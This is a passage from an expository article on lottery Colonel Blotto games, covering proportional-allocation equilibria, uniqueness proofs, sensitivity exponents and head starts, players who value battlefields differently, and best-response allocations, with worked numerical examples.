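When a rival plays carelessly, another allocation can earn more than the equilibrium one. If A puts all 60 units on the first battlefield, B's equilibrium allocation of 20, 12 and 8 earns 6.25, well above the guaranteed 4. B could earn almost 7 by putting a tiny amount on each of the second and third battlefields and the rest on the first. But B would have to know about A's mistake in advance, and would do badly if the forecast were wrong.

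### Why there is no other equilibrium

The guarantee also gives a short proof of uniqueness. In any equilibrium, A must get at least X/(X + Y) of the total value, since A could otherwise do better by switching to the proportional allocation. B must likewise get at least Y/(X + Y). These shares add up to one, so both players get exactly these amounts. If B's equilibrium strategy were anything other than the proportional allocation, then by the strict case of Jensen's inequality A could get more than X/(X + Y) by spending in proportion to value, which contradicts equilibrium. B must therefore play the proportional allocation, and by the same reasoning so must A. The argument also covers mixed strategies, because Jensen's inequality is strict when B's spending varies from one draw to the next.

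Duffy and Matros attribute the unique pure equilibrium to the continuity of payoffs under the proportional rule. Continuity alone isn't enough, as the example with Hirshleifer's difference rule showed. The proof above needs the curve X/(X + z) to be convex.

### Any number of players

*Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015), a theoretical paper that shares its main title with the later experiment, extends the theorem to any number of players with any budgets. The equilibrium is again unique. Each player spends in proportion to the battlefields' values and receives a share of V equal to their share of the combined budgets.

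If a third player, C, joins the example with 25 units, C spends 12.5, 7.5 and 5. A and B keep the same allocations because the formula doesn't depend on rivals. Their expected payoffs are now 4.8 and 3.2, and C's is 2.

Each published proof covers only part of the result. Duffy and Matros omit theirs, writing only that it resembles Friedman's and is "available on request". Feige and colleagues prove both existence and uniqueness, mixed strategies included, but only for players with equal budgets, and they write out the proof for two battlefields. They credit this many-player result to Friedman, whereas Duffy and Matros credit Friedman only with the two-player case. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2020), in *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games*, prove for unequal budgets that the proportional allocations form an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Their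 battles take place one after another, but the result carries over to simultaneous moves, because a player whose rivals all spend in proportion to value faces the same rival spending on each battlefield either way.

The argument in Feige and colleagues' paper also works for unequal budgets. A player's chance of winning a battlefield depends only on their own spending there and the rivals' total, so the Jensen step can treat all rivals as one player with their combined budget. Each player can therefore guarantee a share of V equal to their share of the total budget. In the example, A is sure of 4.8 even if B and C coordinate against A. An equilibrium with three or more players doesn't usually offer this protection. Since the guarantees add up to V, every player gets exactly the guaranteed amount in any equilibrium. By the strict case of Jensen's inequality, each player's rivals must then together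 spend a fixed amount on each battlefield, in proportion to its value.

This determines every individual allocation. The first battlefield holds half of the total value, so A's rivals together spend half of their 65 units on it, or 32.5. B's rivals spend half of 85, or 42.5, and C's rivals half of 100, or 50. These sums add up to 125, which counts each player's spending twice, so total spending on the battlefield is 62.5. Subtracting each sum from that total gives 30 for A, 20 for B and 12.5 for C.

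### The assumptions behind the result

If the players disagree on the values, each can still guarantee the same fraction of the total, measured by their own values, but there is more to win than these guarantees cover. Liu and colleagues cite an example of this case with more than one equilibrium.

The proof also fails when the sensitivity exponent r is above 1, because the curve in the Jensen step is then no longer convex near zero. Robson solves the game for exponents up to 1, which may differ between battlefields, and allows head starts. Friedman's result is the special case with equal exponents and no head starts.

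A third assumption is that the budget is fixed and unspent money is worthless. If every unit a player kept were instead worth 1, on the same scale as the battlefields, both players would hold back most of their money, because an extra unit of spending in the example gains a player only 0.04 or 0.06. Each would spend a quarter of each battlefield's value, which is 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5. Spending would still be proportional to value, but A's larger budget would bring no advantage.

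The players must also care about the total value they win. A player who only wants a majority of that value may have no reason to contest the smallest battlefield.

The theorem requires the battlefields to be independent only in a limited sense. Spending on one must not change the chances of winning another, and winning one must not change the value of another, as it would if two towns were useful only together. The outcomes of the lotteries may be correlated, as long as the players are risk-neutral.

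Risk neutrality matters only when the rule sets chances, since shares involve no risk. For chances, Duffy and Matros suggest in the 2017 paper that one can replace each value v_j with the utility of winning it, and they say the equilibrium then generally changes but remains unique. This suits a player who judges every prize separately, but not one who cares about the total. If A and B each care only about winning at least one battlefield, and the three lotteries are independent, the values 5, 3 and 2 don't affect the equilibrium. A can spend 20 on each battlefield and B 13⅓ in equilibrium, but any other pair of allocations is also an equilibrium if the players' combined spending is the same on all three battlefields. For instance, A could spend 30, 20 and 10, and B 3⅓, 13⅓ and 23⅓.

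## Outcome rules with other sensitivities and head starts

Under the proportional rule, a player who doubles their spending on a battlefield doubles their odds of winning it. In other contests, the odds respond more strongly or more weakly to spending, and economists usually model this with an exponent r, called the sensitivity. A's chance of winning battlefield j is then a_j^r/(a_j^r + b_j^r), and doubling one's spending multiplies the odds by 2^r. If A spends 25 and B spends 15, A wins 56 percent of the time with r = 0.5, 62.5 percent with r = 1, 74 percent with r = 2 and 93 percent with r = 5. As r grows, the rule approaches winner-takes-all.

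The proportional rule therefore also assumes that r = 1. Raffles meet this assumption, because two people who each buy half of a bundle of tickets together have the same chance of winning as one person who buys the whole bundle. With r below 1, a player would gain by splitting the same money between two names, and with r above 1, two allies would gain by pooling their money under one name.

A head start is a factor h_j that multiplies A's side of the formula:

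p_j = h_j·a_j^r/(h_j·a_j^r + b_j^r).

With equal spending, A has a 75 percent chance of winning battlefield j if h_j is 3, and B has that chance if h_j is 1/3. Robson gives the example of a party that is stronger in some regions than in others, regardless of what it spends there.

### Robson's solution

Robson lets every battlefield have its own sensitivity r_j and its own head start, and solves the two-player game for shared values when no r_j is above 1. A's payoff now rises at the rate v_j·r_j·p_j·(1 − p_j)/a_j with spending on battlefield j, and B's at the rate v_j·r_j·p_j·(1 − p_j)/b_j. Dividing one player's equilibrium condition by the other's, as before, gives b_j/a_j = Y/X on every battlefield. Putting this ratio into the outcome rule gives A's chance directly:

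p_j = h_j·X^r_j/(h_j·X^r_j + Y^r_j).

This chance depends only on the budgets and on that battlefield's own rule. A's rates are then equal only if a_j is proportional to the weight

w_j = v_j·r_j·p_j·(1 − p_j).

A spends X·w_j/W on battlefield j and B spends Y·w_j/W, where W is the sum of the weights. Robson writes p_j·(1 − p_j) in terms of the budgets as h_j·ρ^r_j/(h_j + ρ^r_j)², where ρ = Y/X.

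The value v_j has the same effect as before. The sensitivity r_j matters because spending has little effect where the outcome hardly responds to it. The product p_j·(1 − p_j) measures how close the contest is. It is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.1875 if one side wins three times in four, and 0.09 if one side wins nine times in ten. Both players therefore spend 36 percent as much on a 90–10 battlefield as on an even one with the same value and sensitivity.

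If all battlefields share one r and nobody has a head start, r_j and p_j are the same on every battlefield, so they drop out of the comparison. Players then spend in proportion to value, as in Friedman's theorem, and A receives X^r/(X^r + Y^r) of the total value. Someone who sees only the two equilibrium allocations can't infer r.

The equilibrium is unique. For r_j up to 1, each player has only one best reply to an allocation that puts something on every battlefield. In a constant-sum game, a player's strategy from one equilibrium is also a best reply to the opponent's strategy from any other, so all equilibria must have the same allocations.

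### Two examples

Suppose the budgets are equal and two battlefields have the same value, one with r = 1 and the other with r = 0.5. Both contests are even, so the weights differ only through r, and each player puts two thirds of their budget on the first battlefield and one third on the second.

Let both battlefields have r = 1, a value of 10 each, and budgets of 100, and give A a threefold head start on the first. The first battlefield's weight is 10 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.875, against 2.5 for the second. Both players spend about 43 on the first battlefield and 57 on the second, instead of the 50 on each they would spend without the head start. The head start means that A needs less money on the first battlefield and B's money has less effect there. A expects 12.5 and B expects 7.5.

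A would lose very little by ignoring the head start. If A split the budget evenly, B's best reply would be to allocate about 40 and 60, which would raise B's payoff from 7.50 to 7.56.

Robson notes that in a single contest where players choose how much to spend, a larger head start commonly raises spending only while h is below 1. With fixed budgets, it raises spending on a battlefield only while h is below ρ^r, the head start that makes the contest even. If A has 60, B has 40 and r = 1, both players spend most on a battlefield where h is two thirds. Handicapping the richer player just enough to cancel the larger budget therefore draws the most money to a battlefield.

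### How a richer player can end up behind

Robson points out that the richer player can have the lower payoff despite outspending the poorer one on every battlefield. Take the battlefields worth 5, 3 and 2, with 60 for A and 40 for B, r = 1, and a threefold head start for B on the first:

| Battlefield | Value | A spends | B spends | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 1/3 |
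| Second | 3 | 18.7 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 0.6 |

A expects 4.67 of the total of 10, and B expects 5.33. Without head starts, the richer player cannot expect less than half of the total, because their chance of winning is above one half on every battlefield.

### Changing the sensitivity

Raising r_j on a battlefield where neither side has a head start moves value from the poorer player to the richer one. If B has a budget of 120 and A has 200, B gets 43.6 percent of the total value when r is 0.5 everywhere and 37.5 percent when it is 1. If the budgets are equal, changing r_j does not affect either payoff and only shifts spending between battlefields.

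The weights determine how much money moves. With equal budgets, p_j does not depend on r_j, so w_j is proportional to r_j. The fraction s_j of each budget that goes to battlefield j therefore grows with r_j at the rate s_j·(1 − s_j)/r_j. Robson's paper gives a different derivative for spending, h_j + 1, which has the right sign but cannot be correct because it does not depend on the size of the budget. In the example with sensitivities of 1 and 0.5, raising the lower one to 0.6 increases that battlefield's share of each budget from 33.3 to 37.5 percent.

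With unequal budgets, a higher r_j also makes the contest more lopsided, which discourages spending. If nobody has a head start, the weight rises with r_j only until (X/Y)^r_j reaches about 4.7, where the richer player wins the battlefield 82 percent of the time. For sensitivities up to 1, a higher r_j can therefore reduce spending on a battlefield only if one budget is more than 4.7 times the other. With budgets of 10 and 1, each player spends 54 percent of their budget on a battlefield with r = 0.67 and 46 percent on an equally valuable one with r = 1.

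### Advantages already in place

Some advantages, such as a party's loyal voters in a district, exist before anyone spends and do not multiply what a player spends. Robson models these by adding fixed amounts to the two players' spending. This version can leave battlefields empty, unlike the proportional rule.

Suppose each player has a head start equivalent to 50 units on each of two battlefields, worth 2 and 10, and has 100 more units to spend. If both spend all 100 on the second battlefield, an extra unit there adds about 10 × 150/300² = 0.017 to a player's expected payoff, while a first unit on the other adds only 2 × 50/100² = 0.010. Neither player gains by moving units, so neither spends anything on the smaller battlefield until its value exceeds 3.33. If its value rises from 2 to 3, each player's expected payoff still rises by 0.5.

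Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, study both kinds of advantage under winner-takes-all. One player may start with more units on a battlefield, and a unit of one player's budget may count for more than a unit of the other's. They first solve the corresponding all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win. From its solution they derive the distribution that each player's amount on a single battlefield would have to follow in equilibrium. As in the ordinary game, these distributions give an equilibrium only if they can be combined without exceeding either player's budget.

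### Why a sensitivity above 1 causes trouble

For r up to 1, returns to spending always diminish, so an allocation with equal marginal returns on all battlefields is the best one. For r above 1, a player's chance of winning a battlefield is an S-shaped function of spending, with returns that increase at first and diminish later. Where returns increase, an allocation with equal marginal returns can be the worst one.

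Let p be a player's own chance on a battlefield and a their spending there. The chance rises at the rate r·p·(1 − p)/a, and differentiating once more gives

r·p·(1 − p)·(r(1 − 2p) − 1)/a².

Returns therefore diminish as long as r(1 − 2p) is at most 1. This condition always holds for r up to 1. For larger r, it holds for a player whose chance of winning is at least one half, but it can fail for the weaker player. If the condition fails on two battlefields, that player gains by moving a little money from one to the other, in either direction.

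Suppose there are two battlefields worth 1 each, r = 2, and A has a budget of 2 and B a budget of 1. If both players split evenly, B's chance p of winning each battlefield is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and r(1 − 2p) is 1.2, so the test fails. B's expected total is 0.4 from the even split, but it would be 0.5 if B put everything on one battlefield while A still split evenly.

The even split is the only possible pure equilibrium here. For any r, dividing A's condition by B's shows that Robson's formula gives the only possible equilibrium in which both players spend on every battlefield. In a pure equilibrium, no battlefield can have only one player spending on it, since that player could hold it with less money and use the rest elsewhere.

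An even split can pass the test without being B's best choice, because the test covers only small changes. In the example with eight equal battlefields, 200 units for A and 120 for B, setting r = 2 gives B a 26.5 percent chance on each battlefield. Then r(1 − 2p) is 0.94, so the even split passes, and it earns B 2.12 battlefields. But B earns 2.40 by putting 24 units on each of five battlefields and abandoning the other three. Against an opponent who spends x on every battlefield, B gets the most for each unit by spending x·(r − 1)^(1/r) on each battlefield B contests. With r = 2 this is x itself, here 25, and B has enough units for about five battlefields. In this example, abandoning a battlefield starts to earn B more than the even split when r reaches about 1.51.

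Players with equal budgets have more room. With three equal battlefields, a player who abandons one can spend 1.5 times as much as the opponent on each of the other two. This earns 2 × 1.5^r/(1.5^r + 1), which is more than the 1.5 from an even split if 1.5^r is larger than 3, or in other words if r exceeds about 2.71. Below that, no other allocation beats the even split, and the pure equilibrium survives although r is above 1. For n equal battlefields, the same calculation gives the limit

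r = ln(n/(n − 2))/ln(n/(n − 1)).

The limit is 2.41 for four battlefields and 2.15 for eight, and it falls towards 2 as the number of battlefields grows. With only two equal battlefields and equal budgets there is no limit, because a player who gives up one battlefield loses it for certain but can never be sure of winning the other.

Xu and Zhou (2018), in *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game*, show that a pure equilibrium exists for any values and budgets if every battlefield's sensitivity is at most 1. They also construct games in which no pure equilibrium exists because a single battlefield has a sensitivity above 1.

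For example, suppose the two battlefields are still worth 1 each and the budgets are still 2 and 1, but r = 2 on the first battlefield and r = 1 on the second. Under Robson's formula, A spends 1.18 on the first and 0.82 on the second, and B spends half as much on each. B then expects 0.2 + 0.333 = 0.533, but would get 1/1.82 = 0.549 by putting the whole budget on the second battlefield. The formula gives the only candidate for an equilibrium in pure strategies, and B does better by deviating from it, so the game has no such equilibrium.

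In *Pure strategy Nash Equilibrium in 2-contestant generalized lottery Colonel Blotto games*, Li and Zheng (2022) study the same family, in which sensitivities and head starts vary between battlefields. According to Liu and colleagues, Li and Zheng give conditions under which there is at most one pure equilibrium.

### Approximate equilibria with many battlefields

When no exact equilibrium is known, Vu and colleagues construct an approximate equilibrium in mixed strategies. Their method starts from the winner-takes-all rule and also works when players value the battlefields differently.

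When the values are shared, the players draw from the distributions in Roberson's solution, but independently for each battlefield and with a maximum of 2X·v_j/V. B, the poorer player, still draws zero with probability 1 − Y/X. Each player then multiplies all their draws by whatever factor makes them add up to the budget. If A has 200 units and the draws for eight equal battlefields add up to 250, A reduces each one by a fifth. B's draws may all be zero, and then B spends nothing. If B has 120 units in this example, that happens about once in 1,500 plays.

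Before rescaling, the draws follow the General Lotto equilibrium, and neither player could improve on them. Rescaling distorts them, but less as battlefields are added. The total of A's eight draws has a standard deviation of 41, or 20 percent of the budget. With 800 battlefields and 20,000 units, the standard deviation is 2 percent of the budget, so the rescaling factor is nearly always close to 1.

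If the players value the battlefields differently, the first step in computing an approximate equilibrium is to find the ratio between the marginal values of the two budgets. This mostly involves sorting the battlefields by how differently the players value them and solving some cubic equations. The ratio determines which player is stronger on each battlefield. There may be several solutions, and each gives an approximate equilibrium.

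Vu and colleagues prove that the possible gain from deviating, as a fraction of a player's total value, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving this error takes roughly four times as many battlefields. The bound also increases with the inequality between the budgets and with the ratio of the largest value to the smallest, which must stay within fixed limits as n grows. The theorem does not give the constant in the bound, so a player with 50 battlefields can't use it to calculate the size of the error. When the values are shared, the strategy also comes within the same margin of the best payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent.

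The result extends to other outcome rules to the extent that they resemble winner-takes-all. Let ε be an error of the size just described, and let δ be an upper limit on the probability that the outcome rule differs from winner-takes-all by ε or more when one player's amount is random and the other's is fixed. The possible gain is at most 8δ + 13ε of the total value, or 2δ + 5ε if the rule changes smoothly enough.

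For the rule with exponent r, δ is small only if r is very large. To shrink δ, both the number of battlefields and r must grow, with r growing faster. If the unspecified constants are set to 1, an error of 10 percent requires about 230 battlefields and an r of about 5,300. With that exponent, a player who spends a tenth of a percent more than the opponent on a battlefield is a 200-to-1 favourite to win it. The theorem is therefore informative only for contests in which chance plays almost no part. For an r of 3 or 10, where there is often no pure equilibrium but luck still matters, the bound is too weak to be useful.

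### Contests in which players pay for effort

Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, find a much lower limit on r, but in a different game. Their two players have no budgets. Instead, each pays a constant cost per unit of effort, which may differ between them. They fight n battles at once, and a single prize is divided according to how many battles each side wins, for example by giving all of it to whoever wins the majority. One of the paper's examples is the patent litigation between Apple and Samsung, in which courts ruled on many patents together.

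They prove that if r is at most 2/(n + 1), the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player makes the same fixed effort in every battle. This holds for any difference in costs and any division of the prize that treats the players alike and never penalises a win. The limit is 1/2 for three battles and 1/5 for nine. They also show that for any r between the limit and 1, the majority rule has no pure equilibrium if the players' costs differ enough.

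The limit exists because the weaker player can quit. Suppose there are three battles, a prize of 1 for winning at least two, and a weak player whose chance q in each battle is tiny. That player wins the prize with probability about 3q². The first-order conditions imply that the player's efforts have a total cost of about 6r·q². If r is above 1/2, this cost exceeds the expected winnings, and the player would rather quit. A player with a fixed budget saves nothing by quitting, so the equilibrium cannot fail for this reason in the Colonel Blotto game.

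When r is at the limit of 1/2 and a unit of effort costs the stronger player 1 and the weaker player 4, the stronger player wins each battle with probability 2/3 and the prize with probability 20/27, or 74 percent. Each player spends 0.148 in total, which buys the stronger player four times as much effort. The weaker player's expected profit is 0.111.

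## Players who value the battlefields differently

Two firms may value the same markets differently, for instance because one of them has a factory nearby. When the players' values differ, the game is usually not constant-sum. In an example from Liu and colleagues, A values two battlefields at 1 and 5, while B values them at 1 and 0.5. The players' payoffs add up to 6 if A wins the second battlefield and to 1.5 if B does.

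When players value the battlefields differently, competition can leave both worse off than they need be, which is impossible in a constant-sum game. Suppose A has a budget of 0.5 and B a budget of 1. In equilibrium, as shown below, A gets 2.161 and B gets 1.223. If A instead put everything on the second battlefield and B split its budget evenly, A would get 2.5 and B 1.25. Both would prefer this outcome, but it is not an equilibrium, because B could hold the uncontested first battlefield with a tiny amount and move the rest to the second. B would then get about 1.33 and A only 1.67.

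A mere difference in scale changes nothing. If A values every battlefield at three times what B does, dividing A's payoffs by three turns the game back into one with shared values, and Friedman's allocation is still the equilibrium. What matters is whether the ratio

q_j = v_Aj/v_Bj

varies from one battlefield to the next. In the example it is 1 on the first and 10 on the second.

### Why spending in proportion to value stops working

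If A wins battlefield j with chance p_j, an extra unit spent there earns A v_Aj·p_j·(1 − p_j)/a_j. When A spends in proportion to A's own values, v_Aj/a_j is the same on every battlefield, so the return on an extra unit depends only on how close the contest is, p_j·(1 − p_j). The same holds for B. If the players share the same values, proportional spending makes p_j equal everywhere, and neither player gains by moving budget between battlefields. If their values differ, they spend relatively heavily on different battlefields, so some contests are closer than others.

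In the example, with budgets of 0.5 and 1, proportional spending puts 0.083 of A's budget on the first battlefield and 0.417 on the second, and 0.667 and 0.333 of B's. A then wins the first battlefield 11 percent of the time and the second 56 percent. The product p_j·(1 − p_j) is 0.099 on the first and 0.247 on the second, so a small increase in spending would earn either player 2.5 times as much on the second, and both want to move money there.

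Proportional spending can still be an equilibrium by coincidence. The product of the two players' chances of winning a battlefield is the same whether a player's chance is 0.1 or 0.9, so such an equilibrium is possible if each player is the favourite on some battlefields and the favourite's chance of winning is the same on all of them. An example appears below.

### One unknown

As before, both players spend something on every battlefield in equilibrium, and each player's marginal return is equal across battlefields:

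v_Aj·b_j/(a_j + b_j)² = λ_A and v_Bj·a_j/(a_j + b_j)² = λ_B.

Dividing the second condition by the first gives

a_j/b_j = k·q_j, where k = λ_B/λ_A.

The ratio of A's spending to B's therefore now varies across battlefields, and on each one it equals k times the ratio of A's value to B's. The factor k is the same on every battlefield and equals the marginal value of B's budget to B divided by the marginal value of A's budget to A.

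Putting a_j = k·q_j·b_j back into the first condition shows that b_j is proportional to

u_j = v_Aj/(1 + k·q_j)².

B's amounts must add up to Y, so each is Y·u_j divided by the sum of the u_j, and A's amounts follow from the ratio. Only k is still unknown, and A's budget determines it. Let Q be the average of the ratios q_j, weighted by B's spending:

Q = (q_1·u_1 + … + q_n·u_n)/(u_1 + … + u_n).

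A's total spending is then k·Q·Y. Since this must equal X,

X/Y = k·Q.

Q depends on k, which complicates the equation. But Q always lies between the smallest and the largest q_j, so k must lie between X/(Y·q_max) and X/(Y·q_min). As k grows from zero, k·Q varies continuously from near zero to arbitrarily large values, so it must equal X/Y for some k. The two-player game therefore always has an equilibrium. Every solution for k gives an equilibrium, because returns on each battlefield diminish. Players still have no reason to randomise, so there are no other equilibria.

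The result is simpler when written in terms of the chances of winning, p_j. A spends on battlefield j in proportion to v_Aj·p_j·(1 − p_j), and B in proportion to v_Bj·p_j·(1 − p_j). These are Robson's weights for r = 1, except that each player uses their own values.

Each player needs more information than when they share the same values. Player A must know B's budget and values, because k depends on both.

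### The two-battlefield example

With budgets of 0.5 and 1, k must lie between 0.05 and 0.5. Trying k = 0.072 gives u_1 = 0.870 and u_2 = 1.690. Q is then (0.870 × 1 + 1.690 × 10)/2.560, or 6.94, and k·Q comes to 0.50, as required. With budgets of 2 and 1, the solution is exactly k = 0.8. Liu and colleagues give these equilibria:

| | Budgets 0.5 and 1 | Budgets 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends | 0.025, 0.475 | 0.667, 1.333 |
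| B spends | 0.340, 0.660 | 0.833, 0.167 |
| A's chance of winning each | 7%, 42% | 44%, 89% |
| A's payoff | 2.161 | 4.889 |
| B's payoff | 1.223 | 0.611 |

When A is poor, B puts two thirds of its budget on the second battlefield, although B values it only half as much as the first. A spends so little on the first battlefield that B can win it 93 percent of the time with the remaining 0.340. The second is closely contested, so B gains more from extra spending there. When A is rich, the second battlefield is lopsided and the first is close. A then spends only two thirds of its budget on the second, which holds five sixths of A's total value, and B concentrates on the first.

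In this example, a player who ignored the rival's values would lose little. In the first case, if A spent in proportion to A's own values while B kept to the equilibrium allocation, A would get 2.13 instead of 2.161. If B did the same while A kept to the equilibrium allocation, B would get 1.17 instead of 1.223.

### The least each player can get

Proportional spending still guarantees each player their budget share of their own total value, so A's equilibrium payoff is at least X/(X + Y) of A's total and B's is at least Y/(X + Y) of B's. Liu and colleagues prove the same bound without Jensen's inequality, by letting one player copy the other's allocation in proportion. If A switched from any equilibrium allocation to spending X/Y times B's amount on every battlefield, A would use exactly A's budget X and win each battlefield with probability X/(X + Y). A would therefore get that fraction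 of A's total value. Since A's equilibrium allocation is a best reply, it earns at least as much.

This argument works even if A cannot see B's allocation, because the same allocation was one of A's options.

If q_j varies, both players get strictly more than this minimum. Copying the opponent's proportions gives the same spending ratio on every battlefield, but A's only best reply has the ratio k·q_j, so A can do better than copying, and the same argument applies to B. In the example, A's total value is 6 and B's is 1.5. The minimum payoffs for A and B are therefore 2 and 1 when their budgets are 0.5 and 1, and 4 and 0.5 when their budgets are 2 and 1. Every payoff in the table is above its minimum.

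The gain arises because A's chance of winning rises with q_j, so each player wins more often than their budget share on the battlefield they value more relative to the rival, and less often on the other. With budgets of 0.5 and 1, A has a third of the combined budget but wins the battlefield worth 5 to A 42 percent of the time and the other only 7 percent. This kind of specialisation can happen even if both players spend most of their money on the same battlefield, as they do here. With budgets of 2 and 1, both would do even better if A moved first, as the next section explains.

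### When the equation has several solutions

The factor k does not always have a single solution. A higher k raises A's spending relative to B's on every battlefield, which on its own would require a larger budget for A. It also makes u_j fall fastest where q_j is high, so B shifts spending from the battlefields that A cares about most to those with low ratios, and Q falls. If Q falls by a larger percentage than k rises, k·Q goes down, and the same budget ratio can fit more than one k.

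Kim, Kim and Kim (2018), in *A lottery Blotto game with heterogeneous items of asymmetric valuations*, give an example with more than one equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues report. A mirror-image game shows how this comes about. Let A value two battlefields at 1 and 10, let B value them at 10 and 1, and give each player 100 units. The ratios q_j are 0.1 and 10, and k·Q rises, falls and rises again:

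| k | 0.1 | 0.169 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.93 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k·Q | 0.72 | 1 | 1.24 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.39 |

Since the budgets are equal, every k at which k·Q is 1 gives an equilibrium, and there are three:

| k | A spends | B spends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.169 | 0.7, 99.3 | 41.1, 58.9 | 6.29 | 10.21 |
| 1 | 9.1, 90.9 | 90.9, 9.1 | 9.18 | 9.18 |
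| 5.93 | 58.9, 41.1 | 99.3, 0.7 | 10.21 | 6.29 |

In the middle equilibrium, each player spends in proportion to their own values. This is the coincidence mentioned earlier, with each player having a 10/11 chance of winning their favourite battlefield and a 1/11 chance of winning the other.

The other two equilibria are lopsided although the players are in identical positions. When k is 5.93, A puts 58.9 units on the first battlefield, which is worth only 1 to A. B values that battlefield at 10 and spends almost its whole budget there, leaving 0.7 units for the second. A can therefore win the second battlefield 98 percent of the time with 41.1 units, which frees the rest of its budget for the first. B would prefer the middle equilibrium but cannot reach it by changing only its own allocation. If B went back to spending 90.9 and 9.1 while A's allocation stayed the same, B's payoff would fall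 from 6.29 to 6.25.

The equations give no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another, so a player who knows all the values and both budgets still doesn't know what the rival will do. This never happens when the players share the same values.

The problem also does not require exactly equal budgets. This game has three equilibria whenever X/Y is between about 0.81 and 1.24. Kovenock and Roberson found the same under winner-takes-all.

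The valuations do have to differ a great deal. Let ρ be the largest q_j divided by the smallest. If ρ is at most about 34, the equilibrium is unique, whatever the budgets and however many battlefields there are. To see this, consider a 1 percent rise in k. It lowers Q by about 2C/Q percent, where C is the covariance between q_j and p_j, weighted by B's spending, which measures how strongly the two rise together. So k·Q keeps rising as long as 2C is smaller than Q. For a given Q and k, C is largest when every battlefield has either the highest or the lowest ratio, with nothing in between. Even then, 2C/Q cannot exceed

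2·((√ρ − 1)/(√ρ + 1))²,

which is below 1 as long as ρ is less than 17 + 12√2, or about 33.97.

No higher limit would work for all games. If A values two battlefields at 1 and m, B values them at m and 1, and the budgets are equal, the equation for k has the solution k = 1 and two others that satisfy

k + 1/k = m + 1/m − 4.

These are real and different from 1 exactly when m is above 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83), which means ρ = m² is above about 33.97. In the mirror-image game above, ρ is 100. In the example from Liu and colleagues, ρ is 10, so that game has only one equilibrium whatever the budgets.

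### What the literature has settled

Kim and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players, each with their own battlefield values, and characterise all the equilibria for two players. The reduction to a single k does not carry over to three or more players, because one ratio no longer describes how their spending on a battlefield compares. This matters for markets in which many users with fixed budgets compete for computing time, which a later section discusses.

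The standard theorems for proving that an equilibrium exists require continuous payoffs, but payoffs here jump at zero spending. One way around this is to add an outsider who spends a tiny amount on every battlefield. Payoffs are then continuous with diminishing returns, so an equilibrium exists. As the outsider's amounts shrink to zero, the players' combined spending on a battlefield cannot also shrink to zero, because an extra unit there would become ever more valuable and some player would move money back. Nor can only one player be left spending on a battlefield, since that player would want to move nearly all of that money elsewhere. The limiting allocations therefore avoid the jump and are an equilibrium of the original game.

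For two players, Li and Zheng write the equation for k as a polynomial, which Liu and colleagues reproduce. Each positive solution gives an equilibrium, and there are no others. Multiplying out the fractions in X/Y = k·Q gives a polynomial of degree 2n − 1, so a game with n battlefields has at most 2n − 1 equilibria. The mirror-image game reaches this maximum for two battlefields. The same paper also gives the uniqueness conditions mentioned in the previous section.

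Sources differ on how much an earlier paper, Osório's *The lottery Blotto game* (2013), established. Osório claims to give a way to compute all pure equilibria for any values the players might have, and Duffy and Matros credit the paper with extending Friedman's theorem to players who value the battlefields differently. Vu and colleagues write that for such players it provides only approximate numerical results and no tractable formula, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues report an error in it.

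Much of the difference may lie in what counts as computing an equilibrium. Once k is known, the allocations have explicit formulas. But k is a root of a polynomial whose degree is already 5 with three battlefields, and in general it has to be found numerically. Liu and colleagues accordingly say that nobody, including Kim and colleagues, has given a closed-form expression for the equilibria of the generalized game. This matters little in practice, since a computer can quickly search the known range for k. Having several equilibria is a more serious problem, because a player cannot compute which one the rival has in mind.

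## Replying to a known allocation, moving first, and battles in sequence

If B could see A's allocation before spending anything, B would not have to guess which equilibrium A has in mind and would only have to find the best reply to known amounts. Kovenock and Arjona (2019), in *A full characterization of best-response functions in the lottery Colonel Blotto game*, solve this problem whenever A's allocation puts a positive amount on each battlefield.

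Let a_j be the amount A has allocated to battlefield j, and let v_j be the battlefield's value to B, which may differ from its value to A. The first small amount B spends there earns v_j/a_j per unit, so B starts on the battlefield where this ratio is highest. The return on each additional unit falls as B spends more. Once it has fallen to the starting return of the next battlefield, B spends on both and keeps their returns equal. B adds further battlefields in the same way until the budget runs out, and spends nothing on any whose starting return is below the final common return. Liu and colleagues compare the process to filling a vessel with water.

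Equal returns mean that v_j·a_j/(a_j + b_j)² is the same on every battlefield B contests. The players' combined spending there, a_j + b_j, is therefore proportional to √(v_j·a_j). Let S be the sum of these square roots over the contested battlefields, and let T be all the money on them, which is Y plus A's spending there. Then

b_j = (T/S)·√(v_j·a_j) − a_j,

and B's payoff is the total value of the contested battlefields minus S²/T. The formula also works against several rivals if a_j stands for their combined spending.

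Suppose A spends 9 and 1 on two battlefields worth 1 each, and B has 10 units. B's best reply makes combined spending on the two battlefields proportional to the square roots of A's spending, 3 to 1. Since the two players spend 20 in total, combined spending is 15 and 5, and B spends 6 and 4. This earns B 6/15 + 4/5 = 1.2, compared with 1.19 for an even split and 1 for copying A's 9 and 1. If B had 2 units or less, B should put everything on the second battlefield. The marginal return there starts at 1 and falls to 1/9, the starting marginal return on the first, only when B has spent 2. B should put three quarters of any budget above 2 units on the first battlefield.

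### Finding the battlefields to skip

To use the formula, B must know which battlefields to contest. B can find them by ranking all the battlefields by v_j/a_j, from highest to lowest, and adding them one at a time. At each step B computes S and T with the new battlefield included, and keeps it only if its v_j/a_j is larger than (S/T)². B leaves out the first battlefield that fails this test and all those ranked below it.

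Take the battlefields worth 5, 3 and 2 again, and let A spend 20 on each. The ratios v_j/a_j are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. If B has 10 units, the test goes as follows:

| Battlefields included | S | T | (S/T)² | Ratio of the newest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.25 | Keep |
| First and second | 17.7 | 50 | 0.126 | 0.15 | Keep |
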